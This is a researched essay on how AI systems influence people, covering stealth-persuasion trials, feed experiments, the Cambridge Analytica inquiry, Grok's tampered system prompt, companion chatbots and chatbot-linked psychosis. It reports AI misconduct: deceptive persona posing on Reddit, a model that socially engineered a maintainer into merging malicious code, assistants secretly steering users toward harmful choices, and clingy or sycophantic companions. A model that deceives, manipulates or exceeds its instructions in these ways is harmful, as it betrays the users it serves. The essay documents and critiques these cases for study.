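Low reach explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Despite ten or more paid conversations a week, only a third of the stealth group had come across basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives about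 0.07 standard deviations for those who actually heard the argument.

The remaining factor of five comes from what people heard and when they heard it. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. Many people had also heard them weeks before the final survey. Among those who had a suitable conversation within the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually hearing the argument was 0.14, about two fifths of the overt effect. These people may differ from the others, so the figure is only suggestive. Passing remarks seem to persuade people a little, with an effect that then fades, much as we would expect from the other follow-ups.

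Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it in about 1.9 conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for those whose conversations offered the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Because both numbers are so small, the comparison is little evidence of how people would respond to hearing the argument in fifty conversations.

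Users in the stealth group were also 0.13 standard deviations more inclined to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, an effect almost four times as large as the campaign's effect on their opinions. They were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, but they didn't use it noticeably less during the experiment, so the evidence for a commercial penalty comes from their own predictions.

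The experiment does not rule out stronger forms of stealth persuasion. A company could train a model to be persuasive, as the *Science* study did, instead of just giving it instructions. It could also tilt the model's answers on hundreds of subjects for years. Velez and colleagues argue that a broader effort would give outsiders more chances to catch it, because anyone can put the same questions to a chatbot every week and compare the answers. Their choice of topic and the payments to users probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would normally be. A 1-point effect could still decide a close election if it were real and the chatbot reached enough voters.

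### Midterms, fake accounts and the price of a vote

Ordinary use gives a chatbot few chances to change someone's political views. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the US midterm elections, about 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to figures that Velez and colleagues quote. At the 0.51% rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss the election about once every 20 weeks. People who discuss it more often probably follow politics closely, and such people are the hardest to persuade.

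In 2026, a few campaigns used chatbots to text voters rather than wait for them to bring up politics. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. If it had texted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would have replied and 170 to 340 would have stayed in touch that long. Even if all 1,700 had received the full 21-point effect of the basic-income conversation, the campaign would have gained 357 votes. That could win a council seat, but it is only about one vote for every 280 voters texted.

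Tadepalli also argues that if AI had been changing minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the response rate, because viewers can't converse with an advertisement, and an effect of half a point would be too small to detect given a four-point polling error.

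Covert influence operations have not done much better. OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, described five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The models were much weaker then, and a company can only report the operations it catches, which may be the clumsy ones. More recently, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

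Some operations succeed, and these tend to target people who are already paying attention. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Employers read the applications for jobs they advertise, and lying about who is applying takes no special skill at argument.

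Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whose estimate Simon reports, put the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot at $48 to $75, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. For the 20,000 votes in the earlier example, that means roughly $1 million to $1.5 million instead of $2 million, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the money presumably goes on getting voters to start the conversation.

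### Attention or ability

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the hard part is getting someone's attention. Tadepalli makes the same argument and adds that laboratory volunteers are unusually easy to persuade. They trust the AI by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their opinions very strongly. The petition researchers also suspect that attention is the main constraint, since all eight of their tactics worked about equally well once people were talking.

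A month before Tadepalli's article appeared, Linch had suggested that experiments might understate what the models can do, because researchers follow ethical rules that manipulators ignore. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments in the style of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Paid raters put the arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model on the forum itself, without telling its users, and it reached about the 98th percentile for how often it changed people's minds. It did this partly by lying, including by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor.

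The comparison isn't clean, because judging an argument as a rater is different from announcing that it changed one's mind. But Linch is surely right that the lying matters, because an honest chatbot can't claim to have lived through what it is arguing about. Models can also use deceptive methods without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond its instructions and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted.

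Both sides can be right, because the total effect is reach multiplied by the effect per conversation. If dishonest methods doubled the 21-point effect to 42 points, the campaign with 100,000 voters and a 1.7% response rate would gain 714 votes instead of 357. If the effect stayed at 21 points but the response rate rose to 17%, it would gain 3,570. ChangeMyView doesn't count against the attention argument, since everybody who posts there has asked for a reply. Hidden ability could matter a great deal when people are already listening, but the quality of the argument hardly matters when they aren't.

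It is still disputed whether the difficulty of getting people's attention is fixed or whether a machine could learn to overcome it. Linch counts attracting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, along with winning arguments. By that definition, a text message that 98% of voters ignore is a failure of persuasion, and most experiments leave out the hardest part of the task by paying people to stay. This is partly why Linch gives more weight to the weak results outside the laboratory than to the strong results inside it. It also means that AI could become more persuasive outside the laboratory if models got better at making people want to talk to them. To test this, researchers would have to let the AI find its own listeners and count everyone it approached, including those who never replied.

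## Invented worlds and hidden steering

A machine that already controls what people see may not need to attract their attention or win an argument. In this scenario, people reason normally and choose freely, but the machine has arranged what they know so that their choices come out as planned.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant where to have dinner. Her town has 20 restaurants, and she could rank them all if she knew them. The assistant shows her three, and she picks her favourite. It can send her to the one she would rank eighth by showing it with two she would rank lower. The same method works for any of her top 18, and she chooses freely each time. It fails if she remembers another restaurant or asks a friend, so its power depends on how much of her information the assistant controls and how often she looks elsewhere.

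### A town on a table top

In Frederik Pohl's story "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), Guy Burckhardt wakes every morning on 15 June and spends the day surrounded by unusually aggressive advertising. An explosion has killed everyone in his town of 21,000. An advertising man named Dorchin has copied their minds into tiny robots and rebuilt the town on a table top. Dorchin tests campaigns on them each day, counts the sales, and has his crews wipe their memories each night.

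Dorchin leaves the robots free to ignore the advertisements, because customers who bought on command would teach him nothing about customers in the real world. His advantage over the experiments that altered photographs to influence human perception is the nightly reset, which erases the residents' memories of the day. The volunteers in those experiments could not be made to forget the previous picture. The reset also protects the illusion, since residents forget anything they noticed. Burckhardt discovers the truth only because he falls asleep in his cellar, where the crews miss him.

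Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971) creates its false world with drugs. Ijon Tichy wakes up in what seems to be a rich and peaceful 2039. Then a professor gives him an antidote in an elegant restaurant, and the room turns into a concrete bunker and his pheasant into gruel. The planet is freezing and desperately overcrowded, and the authorities hide this because they can't fix it. People who believe they are driving cars are really running through the streets, which explains why everyone is out of breath. (This future turns out to be one of Tichy's hallucinations too.)

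In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep human bodies in capsules and feed a shared simulation into their minds. The film clearly separates the simulation from the real world. *AI Take-Over in Literature and Culture* (Pramanik and Rai, 2023) notes that this departs from the philosopher Jean Baudrillard, whose work inspired the film and who thought people could no longer tell the two apart. His version would be harder to escape and harder to test, because people would have no way to tell whether they had left the simulation.

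In all three stories, the controllers have physical power over people before the illusion begins, and the illusion helps them keep it. Dorchin owns the robots, Lem's authorities can drug everyone, and the machines in *The Matrix* have already won a war.

### Crunchies, Popsie and Starr cigarettes

*The Space Merchants* (1953), a novel by Pohl and Cyril Kornbluth, shows companies steering customers without a fabricated world. Pohl had worked as a copywriter in New York, and the book describes a future in which businesses have taken over from governments and advertising is the best-paid profession. Customers can buy three of the products in the book whenever they like, but each creates a craving for the next. The snack Crunchies causes a craving that only the drink Popsie relieves, Popsie causes a craving for Starr cigarettes, and the cigarettes make people hungry for Crunchies.

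The narrator, Mitch Courtenay, is a leading copywriter whose job is to persuade people to emigrate to Venus despite its dreadful climate. His enemies strand him among ordinary labourers under a false identity, and he has to live as one of the consumers he used to manipulate. Although he knows exactly how the trade works, he still has nothing else to buy. Unlike Dorchin's town, which depends on secrecy, this system can survive exposure as long as people have no better options.

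### Critics and salesmen

The best-known modern account of commercial steering is *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by the business professor Shoshana Zuboff. She argues that technology companies record what people do, use the records to predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions. The companies then start steering behaviour, she argues, because shaping it is the surest way to predict it. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game in which players walk around real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses, including McDonald's in Japan, paid to become locations in the game, which gave players a reason to visit them while still choosing where to walk. Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* describes surveillance capitalism as "epistemic inequality", because the companies know far more about people than people know about them.

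The historian Yuval Noah Harari has issued broader warnings. At Davos in 2020, he said that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans. This formula has no units, so it can't be used to calculate anything, but it implies that enormous amounts of data achieve little if biological knowledge or computing power is close to zero. In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, Harari warned that AI might trap humanity behind a "curtain of illusions" that people would not notice, a scenario closer to Lem's novel than to *Pokémon Go*.

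Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, seemed to confirm such fears. It had obtained Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic who had created a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the quiz, but it also collected data about their friends, so Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people. The company said it could predict people's personalities and choose advertisements to match. When newspapers revealed in 2018 where the data came from, many readers took the company's marketing claims as an admission of what it had done. Pramanik and Rai still state as fact that the firm "manipulated individuals into supporting Trump".

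Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, replies in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that critics like Zuboff assume technology companies lie about everything except how well their advertising works. In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, he calls such criticism "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that repeats its target's self-serving myths. EFF (2020) wrote, when announcing one of Doctorow's talks, that the story about technological mesmerism "originates with Big Tech itself".

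Doctorow thinks advertisers might spend billions on something that doesn't work, and an experiment at eBay supports him. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis had eBay stop paying for the advertisements that appeared when people searched for its name. Ordinary search results brought in 99.5% of the visitors who would have clicked on the advertisements, so eBay had been paying to reach people who were already looking for it. Advertisements may do better when they reach people who weren't already looking.

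Doctorow also argues on his website, Craphound, that the answer affects whether to break up the companies. If five companies really had mind-control rays, a breakup would be dangerous because it would leave thousands of smaller owners with a ray each, but if they are ordinary monopolists, a breakup makes sense.

He doesn't think they are harmless. In a thread that Boing Boing (2020) republished, he says people would believe a monopoly search engine's wrong answers because of its dominance, without any mind control. The restaurant assistant doesn't need a psychological profile of the woman either, as long as it is the one she asks.

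In a similar 2015 experiment, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson had Americans use a mock search engine to read about the candidates in an Australian election, and changed only the order of the results. Undecided people moved considerably towards whichever candidate the top results favoured, and most didn't notice the bias. The effect was smaller during India's 2014 election among real undecided voters, who presumably knew more about their candidates. As with the shoppers and the identical stockings, position mattered most when people had little other basis for choosing.

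### What the regulator found

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent three years investigating the political use of personal data. It examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data in its work on Cambridge Analytica. The company had claimed in its marketing that it held over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that this "may have been an exaggeration".

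Someone who appeared in every dataset that the regulator identified for September 2015 and that had a count of data points per person would have had about 4,130 data points. One dataset supplied 3,000 of these, and it covered only 100 million people. The personality data consisted of 10 data points for each of 30 million people.

The company's analysts mostly used free, widely available software libraries, and the ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. The models were somewhat accurate for the people whose data had trained them, but probably much less so for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

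Microtargeting adds little when its predictions are poor. Suppose a campaign has two advertisements. One moves anxious voters by 3 points and calm voters by 1, and the other does the reverse. If half of voters are anxious, sending the advertisements at random moves people by an average of 2 points. A model that guesses each voter's type correctly 60% of the time raises this to 2.2 points (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1), and a perfect model would raise it to 3. This may partly explain why personalisation added so little in the British chatbot experiments.

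The regulator was investigating how the company handled data, so it didn't measure whether any voter changed their mind. It also couldn't establish which of Kogan's data, if any, the company had used in a particular campaign. It found that the company played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries and limited work on membership data from the political party UKIP.

In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee on disinformation complained that the letter was too narrow. It left out, for example, a Channel 4 News report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter African-American voters from voting. Keeping an opponent's half-hearted supporters at home could well be easier than converting them, just as it was easier in the petition experiments to get supporters to sign than to change opinions. Doubts about the company's personality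 profiles don't show whether such a campaign worked.

### Changing the feed

A social media feed controls much more of what people see than an occasional advertisement does. Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part.

Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithm's ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a simple newest-first order for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not detectably change. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced people's knowledge of the news but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users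 and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. About 35,000 people took part, including a comparison group who left only briefly. Leaving had little or no effect on polarisation. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the statistical standard the researchers had set in advance.

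These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that controls opinions by controlling the feed, but the experiments have weaknesses. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the algorithmic feed in the newest-first experiment contained less misinformation than usual. The participants had also used these platforms for years, and turning an algorithm off for three months may not undo its earlier effects.

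A 2023 experiment on X, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, supports this second objection. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the newest-first feed moved their opinions to the right on some current issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. Neither change affected which party people identified with.

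During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people without the platform's cooperation. They moved posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms up for some people and down for others. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder when those posts were moved up and warmer when they were moved down.

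So feeds can influence opinion, and some of that influence can outlast the algorithm, because people keep choosing sources they wouldn't otherwise have found. But the effects are modest, even though the platforms decided what these people saw every time they opened the app. One likely reason is that people already have opinions and loyalties, and also get information elsewhere.

### An adviser with another master

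Someone who asks an assistant which product to buy often has no opinion yet, and may not consult anyone else. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how much an assistant's hidden aim matters in that situation. They gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each, either about money (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or about emotional problems (such as a quarrel with a close friend). Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were one that probably didn't exist, one over budget, and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

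Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again. The first group's assistant was neutral and told to serve the user's interests. The second group's assistant secretly earned 100 points for getting the user to prefer one harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. The third group's assistant had the same secret scoring and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three assistants knew the user's personality traits.

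| | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, but the effect sizes it reports match the numbers shown here.)

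The tactics made no difference to how many people switched to a harmful option, but they may have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of people whose assistant used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so these percentages represent about eleven people and five people. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

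These effects are far larger than those Velez and colleagues found when a chatbot secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks. That chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, whereas every participant here was already discussing the decision the assistant was meant to influence.

The design also made manipulation easier than it usually is. Participants weren't spending their own money, and the products had no names, so they couldn't check outside reviews. For those few minutes, the researchers controlled everything a participant could find out about a fitness tracker, much as Dorchin controlled his town. The study also had no group without an assistant, so the gap between the groups reflects both the harm the manipulative assistants did and the help the neutral one gave. A better test would let people spend real money on real products, with full access to the internet.

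### Grok's altered instructions

Grok's unprompted remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa show how easily someone inside a company can alter what a chatbot tells its users. On 14 May 2025, somebody at its developer, xAI, changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with the user's messages. Users were posting examples of the remarks within hours. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised and had broken its rules, but didn't say who was responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

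The change required only access to Grok's instructions, not personal data or psychological insight. If Grok had raised the subject only when users asked about South Africa, the change would have been much harder to spot, because each answer would have looked like an ordinary, if slanted, reply. The instruction also controlled the message poorly, since many answers described the claim as disputed. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed anyone's beliefs.

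That February, users had discovered a subtler change by getting Grok to reveal its prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. Leaving out sources is much closer to the restaurant trick, because readers can't see what is missing. Publishing prompts makes this kind of tampering easier to detect, but it wouldn't expose a bias trained into the model itself. Known cases are also a poor guide to how common hidden steering is, because the successful ones are the least likely to become known.

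### A few choices or a whole world

A machine could plausibly control a few choices through a channel people trust. The danger is greatest when people ask for advice on something they know little about and have no strong feelings about, and can't easily tell afterwards whether the advice was bad. Choosing a subscription or an insurance policy fits that description much better than choosing a president. The harm could still be large, because a company could tilt millions of such choices and take a little money from each.

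Controlling someone's whole picture of the world is much harder, because the chances of discovery add up. Suppose each piece of independent evidence a person comes across has a 1% chance of exposing the deception. A lie about one purchase has about a 3% chance of failing if the person comes across three such pieces. A false world has about a 95% chance of failing if they come across 300 (1 − 0.99^300), and one person who finds out can tell the others. Dorchin avoids this by wiping everyone's memory at night, which no real company can do.

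The calculation assumes that people come across outside evidence and pay attention to it, and they may not. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, because most of the students didn't use it to read foreign news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to visit foreign news sites, the students kept reading them afterwards, and their beliefs changed substantially. A restricted picture of the world can therefore last for years without completely deceiving anyone, if people don't feel a need to look beyond it. But the Chinese state had restricted what these students saw, using its power over publishers and internet companies.

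An AI company has no such power, but it might gain some of it if people used one assistant for everything, including checking what it had told them. The 300 pieces of evidence would no longer be independent. If a woman doubts the assistant's advice about a loan and asks the same assistant whether it was right, she learns very little from the answer. A second assistant from a rival company would be a better check, as long as the two companies hadn't trained their models on the same slanted material.

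## Machines that people love or believe in

People who love or revere a machine may not want a second opinion, in which case a second assistant won't help them. In this scenario, the person becomes attached before the machine asks for anything. For example, a man talks to a machine every night for weeks and begins to care what it thinks of him. When it asks for something, he agrees because he wants to please it or is afraid of losing it, so even a badly argued request can succeed.

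Romance scammers have shown that affection can be used to manipulate people largely through typed messages. Americans reported losing $1.14 billion to romance scams in 2023, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. The scammer usually sends affectionate messages for weeks before mentioning money. But scammers are after money from the start, and most of the machines people have fallen in love with so far seem to have had no such aim.

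### Helen, Samantha and CelestAI

In Lester del Rey's story "Helen O'Loy" (1938), Dave, a robot repairman, and his friend Phil, a doctor, give a household robot emotions. She learns how a woman in love behaves from the romantic serials she watches all day, and falls in love with Dave. He runs away to the country, then gives in and marries her. She has her face altered so that she seems to age with him, and when he dies she asks Phil to destroy her and bury her with him. Phil, who narrates, has never married because he loved her too. Helen wants only to make Dave happy, yet she determines the course of both men's lives. Del Rey also anticipated how such a machine might learn to talk about love, since today's chatbots learned partly from romantic fiction.

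In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, who is lonely and going through a divorce, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. He later discovers that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. She could ask all 641 for a favour on the same day, which no human lover could do, but she never does. All the operating systems then leave, and their users have to cope without them.

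The AI in "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), an online story by Iceman, uses affection to get what it wants. A studio builds CelestAI to run a game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI decides the best way to do this is to move human minds into the game permanently, but its maker has forbidden it to do so without consent. So it works out what each player lacks, provides devoted pony friends, and keeps inviting people to stay. As more people accept, the world outside becomes emptier and harder to live in, which gives the rest another reason to agree. The consent rule stops CelestAI from using force but still lets it change the circumstances in which people decide.

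Harari brought these ideas into political debate with his 2023 essay in *The Economist*. He predicted that machines would form intimate relationships with people and use those relationships to change their opinions, and that the competition for people's attention would shift to intimacy. He also expected cults to form around sacred texts written by machines. His main example was Blake Lemoine, an engineer who lost his job at Google after saying publicly that its chatbot was sentient. Harari asked what else AI could get people to do if it could get someone to risk his job, but one engineer's case is weak evidence for his predictions.

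### Four weeks with a friendly machine

Such romances now exist, and some begin by accident. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes "Vera", a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who started using AI to count the calories in her dogs' food. She says she "didn't go in to set up an AI companion", but by November 2025 she and a customised version of Claude were declaring their love for each other.

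To find out how such bonds form, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford varied how friendly a language model was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a pattern in these numbers that made it behave more like a friend. They added or subtracted the pattern in different amounts to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings and experiences. Half the participants discussed personal matters, and the others discussed British policy.

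| Measure (0 to 100) | Lead of friend-like over tool-like models (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 |
| Helpful | no clear difference |
| User felt understood | 10 |
| User felt sad when conversations ended | 6 |
| User saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14 |
| User intended to seek AI companionship in future | 6 |

The friend-like models lost most of their lead in appeal, but only about half of that loss came from people tiring of them. Ratings of the friend-like models fell by about 0.17 points per conversation, while those of the tool-like models rose by 0.19.

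People's sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week with every version of the model, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones, while they felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that wanting had separated from liking, as it does in addiction. However, most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, so part of it may be ordinary sadness that something was ending.

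At the end of the study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't say goodbye (66 points against 36). In a separate study, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation each, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which works out at roughly 28% of people. So good manners explain many of the goodbyes, but probably not all. Moderately friendly models received the most goodbyes. The coldest model also received a surprising number, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

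Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by how their feelings changed, and 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that using a friendly model instead of a cold one puts one extra person in 23 into this group, so most of the 23% would have been in it anyway. Some people would fall into the group by chance, because the sorting depends on two rather noisy trends. When the model was friendly and the conversations were personal, the estimate was one extra person in 11.

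A month of friendliness from an AI had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health, but it made them somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to attachment. Harvard D3, a research institute, lists four signs that psychologists look for: staying close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the world. The trial's main measure covers distress at separation. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes addiction-like patterns. But *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds but no proof of true attachment or addiction.

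The trial provides even less evidence about the second half of the scenario, in which the attached person obeys. Friend-like models raised a measure of reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, by less than 3 points. The researchers did not have the models make any requests. They could have had the models end the month with one, such as to make a donation or change electricity supplier, and checked whether people who had talked to the friendlier models were more likely to agree.

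### Companions that cling

Some commercial companions ask their users to stay. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into longer conversations, claimed to need their care, and pushed the relationship forward, sometimes with unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common this behavior is. In a larger 2025 study, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used guilt, neediness or similar tactics. In their experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, so this influence didn't depend much on love.

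The company can also end the relationship. In February 2023, the makers of Replika, a companion app, switched off its erotic conversations, and users wrote that their partners had become strangers. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports grief as one response to such updates. When people are afraid to lose a machine, whoever can switch it off or charge for keeping it on has power over them.

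### Character.AI

Companion chatbots can cause serious harm that nobody planned. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI based on a character in *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his friends and hobbies, and in February 2024 he killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to her lawsuit, the chatbot had presented itself as his lover, and in their last exchange it urged him to come home to it. Earlier, when he wrote openly about suicide, it had told him not to talk like that.

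The two replies are consistent if the chatbot was just continuing a love story. A character in a romance would beg her lover not to harm himself, and she would also welcome him home. Nothing suggests that the chatbot recognised what he meant by "home" or wanted him dead. But it had no reliable way to stop playing the character when the boy needed it to, and the company had offered it to teenagers anyway.

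Other families also sued. In one Texas case, a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that it could understand why some children kill parents who limit their screen time. In November 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, it and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no court has decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Setzer's age, his other difficulties and his access to a gun make the causes of his death hard to separate. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) recommends banning sexualised companions for minors, banning manipulative design, and requiring companies to have procedures for users who talk about self-harm.

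### Delusions

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. "AI psychosis" is the popular name, though it isn't a diagnosis. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, call it a working construct and propose a feedback loop in which a user hints that he may have made a great discovery, and the chatbot praises the idea and adds detail because it tends to agree with users (sycophancy). He takes the detail as independent confirmation and returns with a bolder claim. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that the loop depends on the user's vulnerabilities and on the chatbot's tendency to make things up.

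Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, had a similar experience in May 2025. *The New York Times* reported that he spent about 300 hours in three weeks discussing a supposed mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT. He repeatedly asked it whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He stopped believing in the theory after he sought a second opinion from Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly wrong.

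Individual cases show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but they rarely show that it started one. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot affirmed his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had triggered the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever, a racing heart and total insomnia, so her doctors had to look for physical causes.

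The best figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Researchers searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 28 whose psychosis seemed linked to using a chatbot, or about one in 7,700. In 64% of these cases, the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse. In three, it seemed to have triggered new symptoms, according to Lee's Korean blog post on the study, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026).

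Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. They had apparently built their delusions from the technology of the day, as Viktor Tausk's patients did with their imaginary boxes of cranks and batteries. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore not proof that using ChatGPT contributed to it.

Of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61% were in their first episode. The researchers' explanation is that people want answers when their minds start to behave strangely, and a chatbot can always supply some. The figure doesn't show that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, because patients in a first episode may have had symptoms before they used the chatbot.

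The count is probably too low, since it misses chatbot use that doctors never ask about and people who don't see a psychiatrist. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notoriously sycophantic model, in May 2024. But chatbot use was also growing quickly, and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about it.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that was some 560,000 people a week. The estimate indicates that a great many people talk to ChatGPT while ill. It doesn't imply that ChatGPT makes people psychotic, because it counts signs of illness whatever the cause, and roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia.

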